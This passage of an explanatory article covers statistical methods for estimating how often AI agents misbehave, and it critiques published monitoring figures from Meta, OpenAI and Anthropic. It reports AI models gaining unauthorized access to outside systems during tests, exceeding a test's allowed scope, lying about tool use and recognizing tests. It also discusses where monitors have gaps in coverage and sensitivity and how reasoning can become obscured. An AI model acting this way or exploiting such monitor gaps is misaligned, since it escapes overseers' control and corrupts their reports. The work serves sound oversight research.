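A bad transcript adds 1/qᵢ to the sum if the company selects it, which happens with probability qᵢ. On average it therefore adds qᵢ × 1/qᵢ = 1, so the sum on average equals the number of bad transcripts. Statisticians call this sum the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and the general method inverse-probability weighting.

For example, the company might select one in ten flagged transcripts and one in 1,000 unflagged ones. It would find about 80 bad transcripts among the flagged ones and count each one as ten. It would find an average of 0.2 among the unflagged ones and count each one as 1,000. The expected total is 800 + 200 = 1,000, which matches the true number.

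The classifier's scores don't have to be calibrated because they affect only each case's chance of selection. The company also doesn't need to know the classifier's error rates or assume that nothing has changed since last month. As Wu and Resnick note, a plain random sample already gives an unbiased estimate for a single population. The scores can help only by making the estimate more precise.

### How to divide 1,000 labels

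The simplest way to use the scores is stratified sampling. The company groups the transcripts by score, labels a random sample from each group, and averages the groups' shares of bad transcripts, weighting each share by the group's size. With two groups, flagged and unflagged, the company has to decide how to divide its 1,000 labels between them.

| Flagged transcripts labelled | Unflagged transcripts labelled | Standard error of the prevalence |
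|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample of 1,000 | | 0.100 points |
| 11 | 989 | 0.096 points |
| 50 | 950 | 0.061 points |
| 167 | 833 | 0.053 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.064 points |
| 900 | 100 | 0.141 points |

With 1,000 labels, the most precise estimate comes from labeling 167 flagged transcripts and 833 unflagged ones. A plain random sample would need about 3,500 labels to be as precise. But labeling 900 flagged transcripts and only 100 unflagged ones gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the scores and labeling 1,000 transcripts at random.

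The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of bad transcripts in the group. When p is small, the square root is close to √p. In the example, a flagged transcript is about 370 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one, but it should be only about 18 times as likely to be selected.

Even with a useless classifier, the company's estimate would still be right on average and only slightly less precise than one from a plain random sample. With the 167–833 split, the standard error would be 0.108 points if the flags were random and 0.109 points if the classifier had missed every bad transcript.

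The company doesn't know p for each group in advance, so it has to guess or label a small pilot sample. Wei, Zufall and Jia tested this on 1.7 million comments from news sites in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023). The Act requires online platforms in the European Union to report the accuracy of their automated moderation. The researchers built a crude filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. It was almost 95 percent accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 4.1 percent of the comments it left up were toxic.

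Wei and colleagues then used a separate classifier to divide the remaining comments into groups, and counted the labels needed to estimate that 4.1 percent to within a fifth of its value. The best designs needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample, and the worst needed about the same number as the random sample. They recommend groups of equal size and a pilot sample in each. Too many groups waste labels, because each one needs its own pilot.

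### Missed cases and exact intervals

The unflagged group contains a fifth of the bad transcripts, but with the best split it accounts for 83 percent of the estimate's variance. Each unflagged transcript in the sample represents almost 1,190 others, so finding one bad transcript raises the estimate by 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the true prevalence.

The 833 unflagged transcripts contain 0.17 bad ones on average, and about 85 percent of the time the team will find none. The estimate is then about 0.08 percent. If the team finds at least one, the estimate jumps to about 0.20 percent or more. These results average out to 0.10 percent, but the estimate in any one month is rarely close to that.

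The usual formula for a confidence interval fails when the unflagged sample contains no bad transcripts. Suppose the team finds 12 bad transcripts among the 167 flagged ones and none among the 833 unflagged ones. The formula treats the rate among unflagged transcripts as exactly zero and gives an interval from about 0.04 to 0.12 percent. If the classifier had missed 1,000 bad transcripts instead of 200, the true prevalence would be 0.18 percent, above that range. The team would still have a 43 percent chance of finding none in the unflagged sample, and would then probably report much the same interval.

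An exact method accounts for this possibility. If a random sample of n contains no cases, the true rate p could still be positive, and the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

With 833 labels, the upper limit is 0.36 percent of unflagged transcripts, or about 3,550 bad ones, so the company can't rule out a prevalence of about 0.4 percent. A plain random sample of 1,000 with no bad transcripts would give an upper limit of 0.3 percent, so the scores haven't helped rule out a large number of missed cases. They have mainly raised the lower limit. Twelve confirmed cases among 167 flagged transcripts show that prevalence is at least about 0.04 percent, while a plain random sample of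 1,000 would contain only one bad transcript on average.

Exact confidence intervals are harder to calculate when items have different chances of selection. *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* describes a common approach, used in a survey of drug use in Northern Ireland. Analysts use the exact formula but replace the number of people surveyed with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Waymo argue in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* that intervals for rare events in weighted samples need new methods.

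The company can reduce the uncertainty that missed cases add to the estimate by splitting the unflagged transcripts into two groups. Suppose 150 of the 200 missed cases are among the 50,000 transcripts that scored just below the threshold. If the company samples those 50,000 transcripts as a third group, the standard error falls from 0.053 to 0.039 points. Splitting the flagged transcripts at a score of 0.9 instead would lower it only to 0.052.

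Even with the two original groups, precise estimates take many labels. An estimate with a relative error of at most 20 percent needs roughly 100 positive labels, according to *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019), which discusses videos that break a platform's rules. In the running example, a plain random sample would need 100,000 transcripts to include that many positives. Splitting the sample optimally between flagged and unflagged transcripts would give the same precision with about 29,000.

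### Pinterest's daily measurements

The system at Pinterest that Dobi and colleagues describe has used this method every day for more than a year. It measures prevalence by views rather than posts. Each day the system gives every post a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect the chance of selection, and Pinterest normally sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, however low its score. If a new post has no score yet, the system can give it a typical one, such as the day's median.

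The chance of drawing a post is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled post's views by this chance, adds up the results for the violating posts, and divides that total by the same sum for all sampled posts. This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator. When both exponents are 1, the views cancel out, and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1/(score + ε).

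A sample of four posts might contain two that violate the policy, with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and two that are harmless, with scores of 0.1 and 0.02. If we ignore ε, their weights are 1.25, 2, 10 and 50. Half of the sampled posts are violations, but the estimate is 3.25/63.25, or about 5 percent of views.

A language model receives the images and text of each sampled post along with the written policy, and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence. Across all policies, it can label more than a million posts a day, about 100 times as many as human reviewers could, and each label costs about 5 percent as much as a human one. Before using the model for a new policy, Pinterest compares its labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers.

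The next table shows how many times more violations the samples contained than samples weighted by views alone. It also shows the typical number of labels per day and the smallest week-to-week change that the system can reliably detect, as a percentage of average prevalence.

| Policy area | Increase in violations found | Labels per day | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
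| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

"Reliably" here means an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. The calculation compares two seven-day averages and assumes that each day's errors are independent. Dobi and colleagues call this a best case and check it against past data.

Pinterest keeps the prevalence of violations confidential, but they are probably much more common than misbehavior in the running example. By the same calculation, the company in that example would need almost 180,000 labels a day to detect a 6 percent change, which is several times the number of transcripts its agents produce daily.

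Dobi and colleagues also ran simulations with 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5 percent of them violations, and a sample of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46 percent narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15 percent. But with γ at 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, even though a fifth of the sampled posts were violations. At γ = 4, a few low-scoring posts had such large weights that the 10,000 labels gave only about as much precision as 100 equally weighted ones. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

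Another simulation used safety scores that were worse at separating violations from harmless posts. The bias in the estimated prevalence stayed below 0.3 percent of the true prevalence. The confidence interval became 27 percent wider with moderately worse scores and 63 percent wider with much worse ones, so the poor scores made the estimate less precise but not invalid.

### Unbiased only if the labels are right

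Those simulations assumed that every label was correct. In practice, Pinterest's system gives an unbiased estimate of the share of views that the language model would label as violations. Weighting cannot remove the model's mistakes, and Pinterest normally reports the estimate without correcting for them. An earlier version of the paper described the Rogan–Gladen correction as optional. The current version says to apply it when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias relative to human reviewers approaches the smallest detectable change.

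The first of these conditions is hard to check for rare violations. If the measured prevalence is 0.1 percent, the company has to know whether the false positive rate is below 0.01 percent. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 30,000 posts that experts had judged harmless, none of which the model had labelled as violations.

The posts used for this check should come from the same weighted sampling, because the model may make more mistakes on widely seen or high-scoring posts. Dobi and colleagues add that most of the model's false positives are borderline posts, so an inflated figure still reflects something that users might dislike. However, the inflated figure is not a correct measure of policy violations.

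Labelling errors would be even more damaging in the running example. If a language model wrongly labelled 1 percent of the 833 unflagged transcripts as bad, it would produce about eight false cases. Each would stand for almost 1,190 transcripts, and together they would add one percentage point to the estimate, ten times the true prevalence. A person should therefore check every unflagged transcript that the model labels as bad, although this won't reveal bad transcripts that the model labelled as fine.

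### Ruling out very rare misbehavior

Some misbehavior would be serious even if it were much rarer than one case in a thousand. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) notes that at today's volume of use, a behavior with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day.

A company might want to show that a behavior occurs in fewer than one in ten million transcripts. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) faces a similar problem when it decides how many food samples to test. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) gives the chance of finding at least one violation in n random samples as 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ, where v is the true violation rate. Setting this to 95 percent gives the following sample sizes:

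| Rate to rule out | Random transcripts needed, with no bad ones among them |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |
| One in ten million | about 30 million |

At one minute per transcript, reading 30 million would take one person working full time about 280 years. The company in the example also has only a million transcripts a month. If it read them all correctly and found no misbehavior, it would know that there was none that month. But it could only rule out future misbehavior rates above about three in a million.

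A classifier can greatly reduce the number of transcripts people need to read if the company makes an assumption about how much misbehavior it misses. Suppose the classifier catches at least 80 percent of cases of misbehavior and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless transcripts. The company could run it on 37.5 million transcripts and have people read the 375,000 or so that it flags. If none of those showed misbehavior, the company could rule out a rate above one in ten million.

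This conclusion depends entirely on the 80 percent figure, which the company can't measure for a behavior it has never seen. It could test the classifier on invented examples, but GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that such tests of AI companies' monitors are informative only if the examples resemble real cases.

The 3/n rule also assumes that reviewers would recognize the misbehavior if they saw it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If reviewers would notice only half of the transcripts that contain misbehavior, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

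An upper limit should not be mistaken for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the 3/n rule, which gives an upper limit on frequency, for side effects that never appeared in trials. It adds that they advise against calculating frequencies from the reports that doctors and patients choose to send in. But a small trial gives a high upper limit even for a side effect that almost never happens, so the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is.

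Developers testing a model before release can also generate as many responses as they like. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from a version of the model that they had altered to misbehave more often. They weighted each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method works like inverse-probability weighting, but it measures the chance of a harmful response to a given prompt. Even harmless-looking changes in wording could change that chance by several orders of magnitude, so the prevalence in live traffic also depends on what users ask.

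### A ranked queue and a random audit

A company can use its scores to find bad transcripts and still get a valid estimate if it reviews the top-ranked transcripts and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, suppose the team has time for 2,000 reviews a month. It reads the top 1,000 transcripts and finds 286 bad ones. It then draws 1,000 at random from the remaining 999,000, about 134 of them flagged and 866 unflagged, which is now the best split.

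The transcripts from the queue were certain to be read, so each counts once. The company adds the number of bad ones among them to the weighted total from the audit. The standard error is 0.051 points, barely lower than the 0.053 it would get from 1,000 sampled labels without a queue, because the queue provides no information about the unflagged transcripts.

The audit will find only about seven bad transcripts. If the team had spent all 2,000 reviews on the queue, it would have found about 426 in total instead of 293, so producing the valid estimate means finding about 133 fewer that month. A smaller audit would leave more reviews for the queue, and the company could combine several months of results. Twelve audits of 1,000 would reduce the standard error of the yearly average to about 0.015 points, if the company kept the same policy and definition of misbehavior all year.

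The company should draw the audit sample after the queue closes and record every transcript's chance of selection. Reviewers shouldn't replace a tedious transcript with a more interesting one, because the recorded chances would then be wrong. Hiding the scores from reviewers also helps, since a reviewer who knows that a transcript scored 0.02 may read it less carefully.

Lawyers already use a similar audit in large lawsuits, where software ranks documents by relevance and people read only some of them. Lawyers can then check a random sample of the unread documents for relevant ones, which is called an elusion test. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, an article from the law firm Hunton, describes a case in which a US court found such a test reasonable and proportional. In *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Li and Kanoulas (2020) sample during the review itself to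 estimate how many relevant documents remain, so reviewers know when to stop.

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns that sampling only unread documents can overstate the share of relevant documents that a review has found. It recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have already labelled too. For a safety team, this would mean having a second person reread a random sample of the queue, because the estimate counts the first reviewer's labels as correct.

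The US Internal Revenue Service, which supplied the data for Henderson and colleagues, runs its queue and its random audit as separate programs. The queue selects tax returns with a high predicted underpayment, while the random audit covers about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The researchers tested a method that combines the two by selecting returns at random, giving those with higher predicted underpayments a higher chance of selection, and then weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. The table compares two versions of this method with other ways to choose 600 returns a year.

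| Method | Underpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predicted underpayments | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Weighted random selection, version 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted random selection, version 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Weighted random selection found almost as much unpaid tax as choosing the highest predictions and nearly eliminated the bias. But its estimates varied about twice as much as those from purely random audits, so it would better suit an agency that can average its results over several years than one that needs a precise figure every year.

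## What do AI developers' misbehavior figures support?

Meta and OpenAI have both published figures on how often their AI systems misbehave. Both companies used language models to do the counting, and none of the figures comes from a random audit with human labels. The conclusions each figure supports depend on what the company counted, which traffic it examined, and what it knows about its classifier's errors.

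### Meta's 29 percent

Nanda and colleagues report that 29.2 percent of runs by Meta's coding agents were flagged, or 12,499 out of about 42,800. They drew the runs at random from five consecutive weeks of real use, so the sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

To decide what to look for, they studied hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "Dislike" button, then built classifiers for four common problems: ignoring instructions, making changes nobody asked for, getting stuck in a loop, and repeatedly failing to use a tool. A run counts if any of the four classifiers flags it. Problems that users hadn't noticed were unlikely to be among the four, so the figure is poor evidence about concealed misbehavior.

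Each classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with a few examples taken from users' complaints. Meta planned to act on the flags, so the researchers required a precision of at least 80 percent. They don't report sensitivity, and nobody can convert the flag rate into a prevalence without it:

prevalence = flag rate × precision / sensitivity.

The table applies this formula to the 29.2 percent.

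| Sensitivity | Prevalence if precision is 80% | Prevalence if precision is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26% | 29% |
| 80% | 29% | 33% |
| 60% | 39% | 44% |
| 40% | 58% | 66% |

With a precision of 80 percent, at least 23.4 percent of runs would be truly bad, whatever the sensitivity. But the 80 percent minimum applies to each classifier separately, and the published figure combines all four. Together the classifiers raised 17,893 flags on the 12,499 flagged runs. If a fifth of those flags were false, and each false flag fell on a run with no other flag, 3,579 runs would be counted by mistake. That leaves a lower bound of 8,920 runs, or 20.8 percent.

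Even this bound assumes that the classifiers are as precise in ordinary traffic as they were in Meta's tests. The paper mentions human-labelled samples but doesn't give their size or the share of bad runs in them. Suppose half of the test runs were bad, and a classifier caught 80 percent of those and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the rest. Its precision in the test would be 80 percent. With the same error rates, it would flag 29.2 percent of runs in ordinary traffic if only 15.3 percent were bad, and its precision would be 42 percent.

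The researchers also compared two models. Flags for ignored instructions fell from 18.69 percent of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.19 percent with Claude Opus 4.5, while flags for loops rose from 2.18 to 3.59 percent. Both changes are far too large to be chance. If precision was at least 80 percent for each model, false alarms alone can't explain them either. For loops, correct flags would have risen from at most 2.18 percent of runs to at least 2.87 percent. But a change in sensitivity could explain the rest of each change. A rise from 60 to 79 percent would be enough for loops, and a fall from 80 to 71 percent would be enough for ignored instructions.

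Meta's experiments with corrective advice avoid some of these problems. In one, the classifiers checked two random groups of runs, but the agents in only one group received advice after a flag. The classifiers flagged 15.1 percent of checks in the group with advice and 18.6 percent in the other. The comparison is imperfect because the advice is added to the record that the classifiers process at the next check, which may affect what they flag.

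A separate experiment used measures that don't depend on the classifiers. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 percent, and engineers intervened 4.2 percent less often. These results are good evidence that the advice helps, even though it is still unknown how often misbehavior occurs.

### OpenAI's count of zero

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the monitor had covered tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming.

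If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the moderate alerts amount to about 3 per 100,000 runs. Meta's flag rate is almost 9,000 times as high. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave better, because Meta counts everyday nuisances such as failed tool calls.

Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to provoke misbehavior. Those alerts don't belong in an estimate of how often agents misbehave in normal work. If OpenAI also published how many times its red-teamers succeeded in provoking misbehavior, readers could calculate the share of those cases that triggered an alert, which is the monitor's sensitivity to provoked misbehavior.

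Whether the monitor raises any alerts at the highest level also depends on its sensitivity. By the 3/n rule, no alerts in 30 million runs puts the rate of such alerts below about one in ten million. A conclusion about scheming itself depends on how many real cases the monitor could have missed. If it catches each case independently with probability s, the chance that it misses all k cases is (1 − s)ᵏ. The table gives the largest k for which this chance is at least 5 percent.

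| Sensitivity to the most serious behavior | Cases that could have gone unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

The absence of alerts is reassuring if the monitor is even moderately good, since a few dozen cases in tens of millions of runs would be very rare. But misses may not be independent. If the monitor can't detect one kind of scheming at all, the absence of alerts puts no limit on how often that kind happened.

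### What agreement with employees shows

OpenAI's main evidence about sensitivity is that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not reported. The value of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If there were 10 reports and the monitor caught them all, we could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 74 percent of the kind of incident that employees report. With 50 reports, that minimum would rise to 94 percent.

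Even a large number of reports would cover only incidents that a person noticed, and those are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. Suppose agents caused 1,000 incidents, of which 300 were obvious and 700 were subtle. The monitor catches all the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones, or 440 in total. Employees report 30 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has flagged every reported incident and found 410 more, yet its sensitivity is only 44 percent.

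Ecologists' standard method for estimating an animal population from two overlapping counts would give the wrong answer here. It multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 440 × 30 / 30 = 440 and would suggest that the monitor had found everything. The method assumes that an animal found by one observer is no more likely to be found by the other, but here both are more likely to find the obvious incidents.

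The agreement rules out a monitor that misses most obvious misbehavior. A better test of sensitivity would use incidents found by a method that doesn't depend on how visible they were, such as reading a random sample of runs in full, provided the sample is large enough to contain incidents.

### Runs that the monitor never reads

A monitor can't flag traffic it doesn't receive. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) therefore puts coverage first among the six claims it calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies to test. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI that partly addressed coverage. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the resulting estimate, which is roughly 75 to 94 percent of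 internal agent traffic.

If misbehavior is equally common in monitored and unmonitored runs, a monitor's sensitivity over all runs is its sensitivity on the runs it covers multiplied by the share of runs it covers. For example, a monitor that covers 75 percent of runs and catches half the cases of misbehavior in them catches 37.5 percent of all cases. If misbehavior is more common in the unmonitored runs, perhaps because they use experimental tools, the monitor catches a smaller share of all cases.

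Anthropic's coverage also has gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, says that roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agents reaches its monitor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. A dashboard would have shown no flags for those chats, whatever the contractors had asked.

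A count of incidents can be too low if the search leaves out some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had left out.

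Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence of high sensitivity. Even if the four had been a random selection of all incidents, the result would only show with 95 percent confidence that the search catches at least 47 percent of incidents. They also don't fairly measure the search's sensitivity, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the wider search.

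Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do the same thing, so this rate doesn't measure how likely the model is to misbehave when it can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test that always gave the model that opportunity. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 35 percent. That rate applies to those test conditions and would be a poor estimate for ordinary use.

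### OpenAI's forecasts before release

OpenAI has also tried to predict misbehavior rates before it releases a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, it grades replies from real traffic in the same way, so the researchers can compare the predicted rate with the measured rate. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

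The rates are per reply and cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out business accounts, the API, coding agents, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Across 60 combinations of a category and a release, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts that had previously caused trouble, covers fewer categories. In those categories, 13 rates changed by at least that much, and the direction was correct for 12 of them with the new forecasting method and for 7 with the older one.

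The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because the measured rate had tripled. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The measured rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and they consider these differences fixable.

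The correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation did not beat this simple forecast overall, as the researchers had hypothesized in their registration. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. It did better where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories.

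### Why the same grader can hide its own errors

Using the same graders before and after release makes this a fair test of forecasting. The new model writes the replies both times, so its style should affect the graders in the same way, and any remaining difference comes from the conversations or the simulated environment. But the comparison doesn't reveal grading errors that occur both times.

Suppose the true rate of some misbehavior is 10 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 in real traffic. The forecast is then too low by a factor of two. Here is what three different graders would report:

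| Grader | Forecast | Measured after release | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 20 | 2.0 times |
| Misses 80% of cases | 2 | 4 | 2.0 times |
| Catches every case but also flags 30 harmless replies per 100,000 | 40 | 50 | 1.25 times |

The second grader's measured rate is a fifth of the true rate, but comparing it with the forecast doesn't reveal the error. The third grader makes the forecast look more accurate because its false alarms add the same amount to the forecast and the measured rate. With enough false alarms, OpenAI's forecast could closely match the measured rate for a kind of misbehavior that never occurs.

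Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates come from graders that may be imperfect. They reused graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, but a validation has to be very precise when rates are this low. One grader checks whether the model's reasoning mentions being in a test, and it flagged only 2.2 replies per 100,000. Its false positive rate therefore can't be much above 0.0022 percent, but all of those flags could still be false.

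False alarms would be fairly easy to remove. At 2.2 flags per 100,000 replies, a sample of 700,000 contains about 15 flags, which one person could read in a day. Even the most common category, fabricated facts, would have about 2,260 flags. The confirmed cases would give a lower bound on prevalence, though finding missed cases would take far more work.

The study also used an automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to look for misbehavior outside its 20 categories. The audit found none, and the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, or about 20 cases in the sample. This limit assumes that the audit never overlooks a kind of misbehavior that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin, because although the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, that is one fairly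 common behavior.

### Does a monitor catch as much from a new model?

When a company changes its model, an unchanged monitor can start catching a smaller share of misbehavior. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 replies and the monitor catches 80 percent of those cases. The new model misbehaves in 200 of every 100,000, but the monitor catches only 40 percent. The company measures 80 cases per 100,000 replies both times and concludes that the rate of misbehavior hasn't changed.

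Such changes can be large. In Fiedler's test, the judges' error rates differed greatly between two models answering the same questions. The judges were looking for correct answers rather than misbehavior, but safety monitors also have to read text from models that write differently.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are especially vulnerable to such changes. In the OpenAI study, a reply counts as containing a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. A model that made up just as many facts would have a lower measured rate if its reasoning no longer indicated this. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to obscure their intentions.

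Training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its behavior. If training rewards a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that it had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of "grading pressure" quite a lot.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on tests of its monitoring. It lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. Either could lower a monitor's sensitivity without this showing in the flag rate.

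In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

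That reason weakens with each more capable model, so the company has to rely more on monitors whose sensitivity to that model is unknown. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so it doesn't measure that sensitivity either. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

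A serious incident can go unnoticed for months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's system in January. That happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use. But the transcript had existed for about seven months before anyone noticed the incident, and Anthropic found it only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

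A company can measure sensitivity separately for each model by collecting examples of misbehavior from that model's own transcripts, having people confirm them, and counting how many the monitor flags. It needs a fairly large number of examples, because with only 100 per model, a fall in sensitivity from 80 to 70 percent would not be statistically significant more than half the time. The examples also have to resemble real misbehavior.

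A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real traffic, it classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a good reason to prefer simulations to traditional tests for estimating how often misbehavior occurs, even with the same imperfect graders.

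### The case for publishing imperfect rates

Meta used its flags to decide when to advise an agent, so it was reasonable for Nanda and colleagues to put precision first. Advice after a false flag can interrupt an agent that is doing well, while a missed case leaves things as they were. Engineers can also use the comparison between models to decide where to look, even if they have to confirm what they find. But it is a mistake to quote the 29 percent as the share of coding runs that go wrong.

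OpenAI's forecasts have the advantage that they can be proven wrong. Williams and colleagues argue that a company makes its risk assessments more transparent to outsiders by stating its expected rates before release and reporting the measured ones afterwards. In their own study, they registered a rate of 74 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, then discovered that the correct number was 267.7. With the wrong number, their method had looked better on average than repeating the previous model's rates. They published the corrected result, in which their method looked slightly worse.

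A wrong forecast can also help the company. OpenAI could trace much of the error in its calculator hacking forecast to its simulated environment only because it had first committed to a number. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

If developers waited for perfect measurements, they would usually publish nothing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. Outsiders learned about several of the problems described above, including the overlooked transcripts and the filters that were off, because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that published only its flag rates would look more reliable than one that also explained what its monitors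 had missed.

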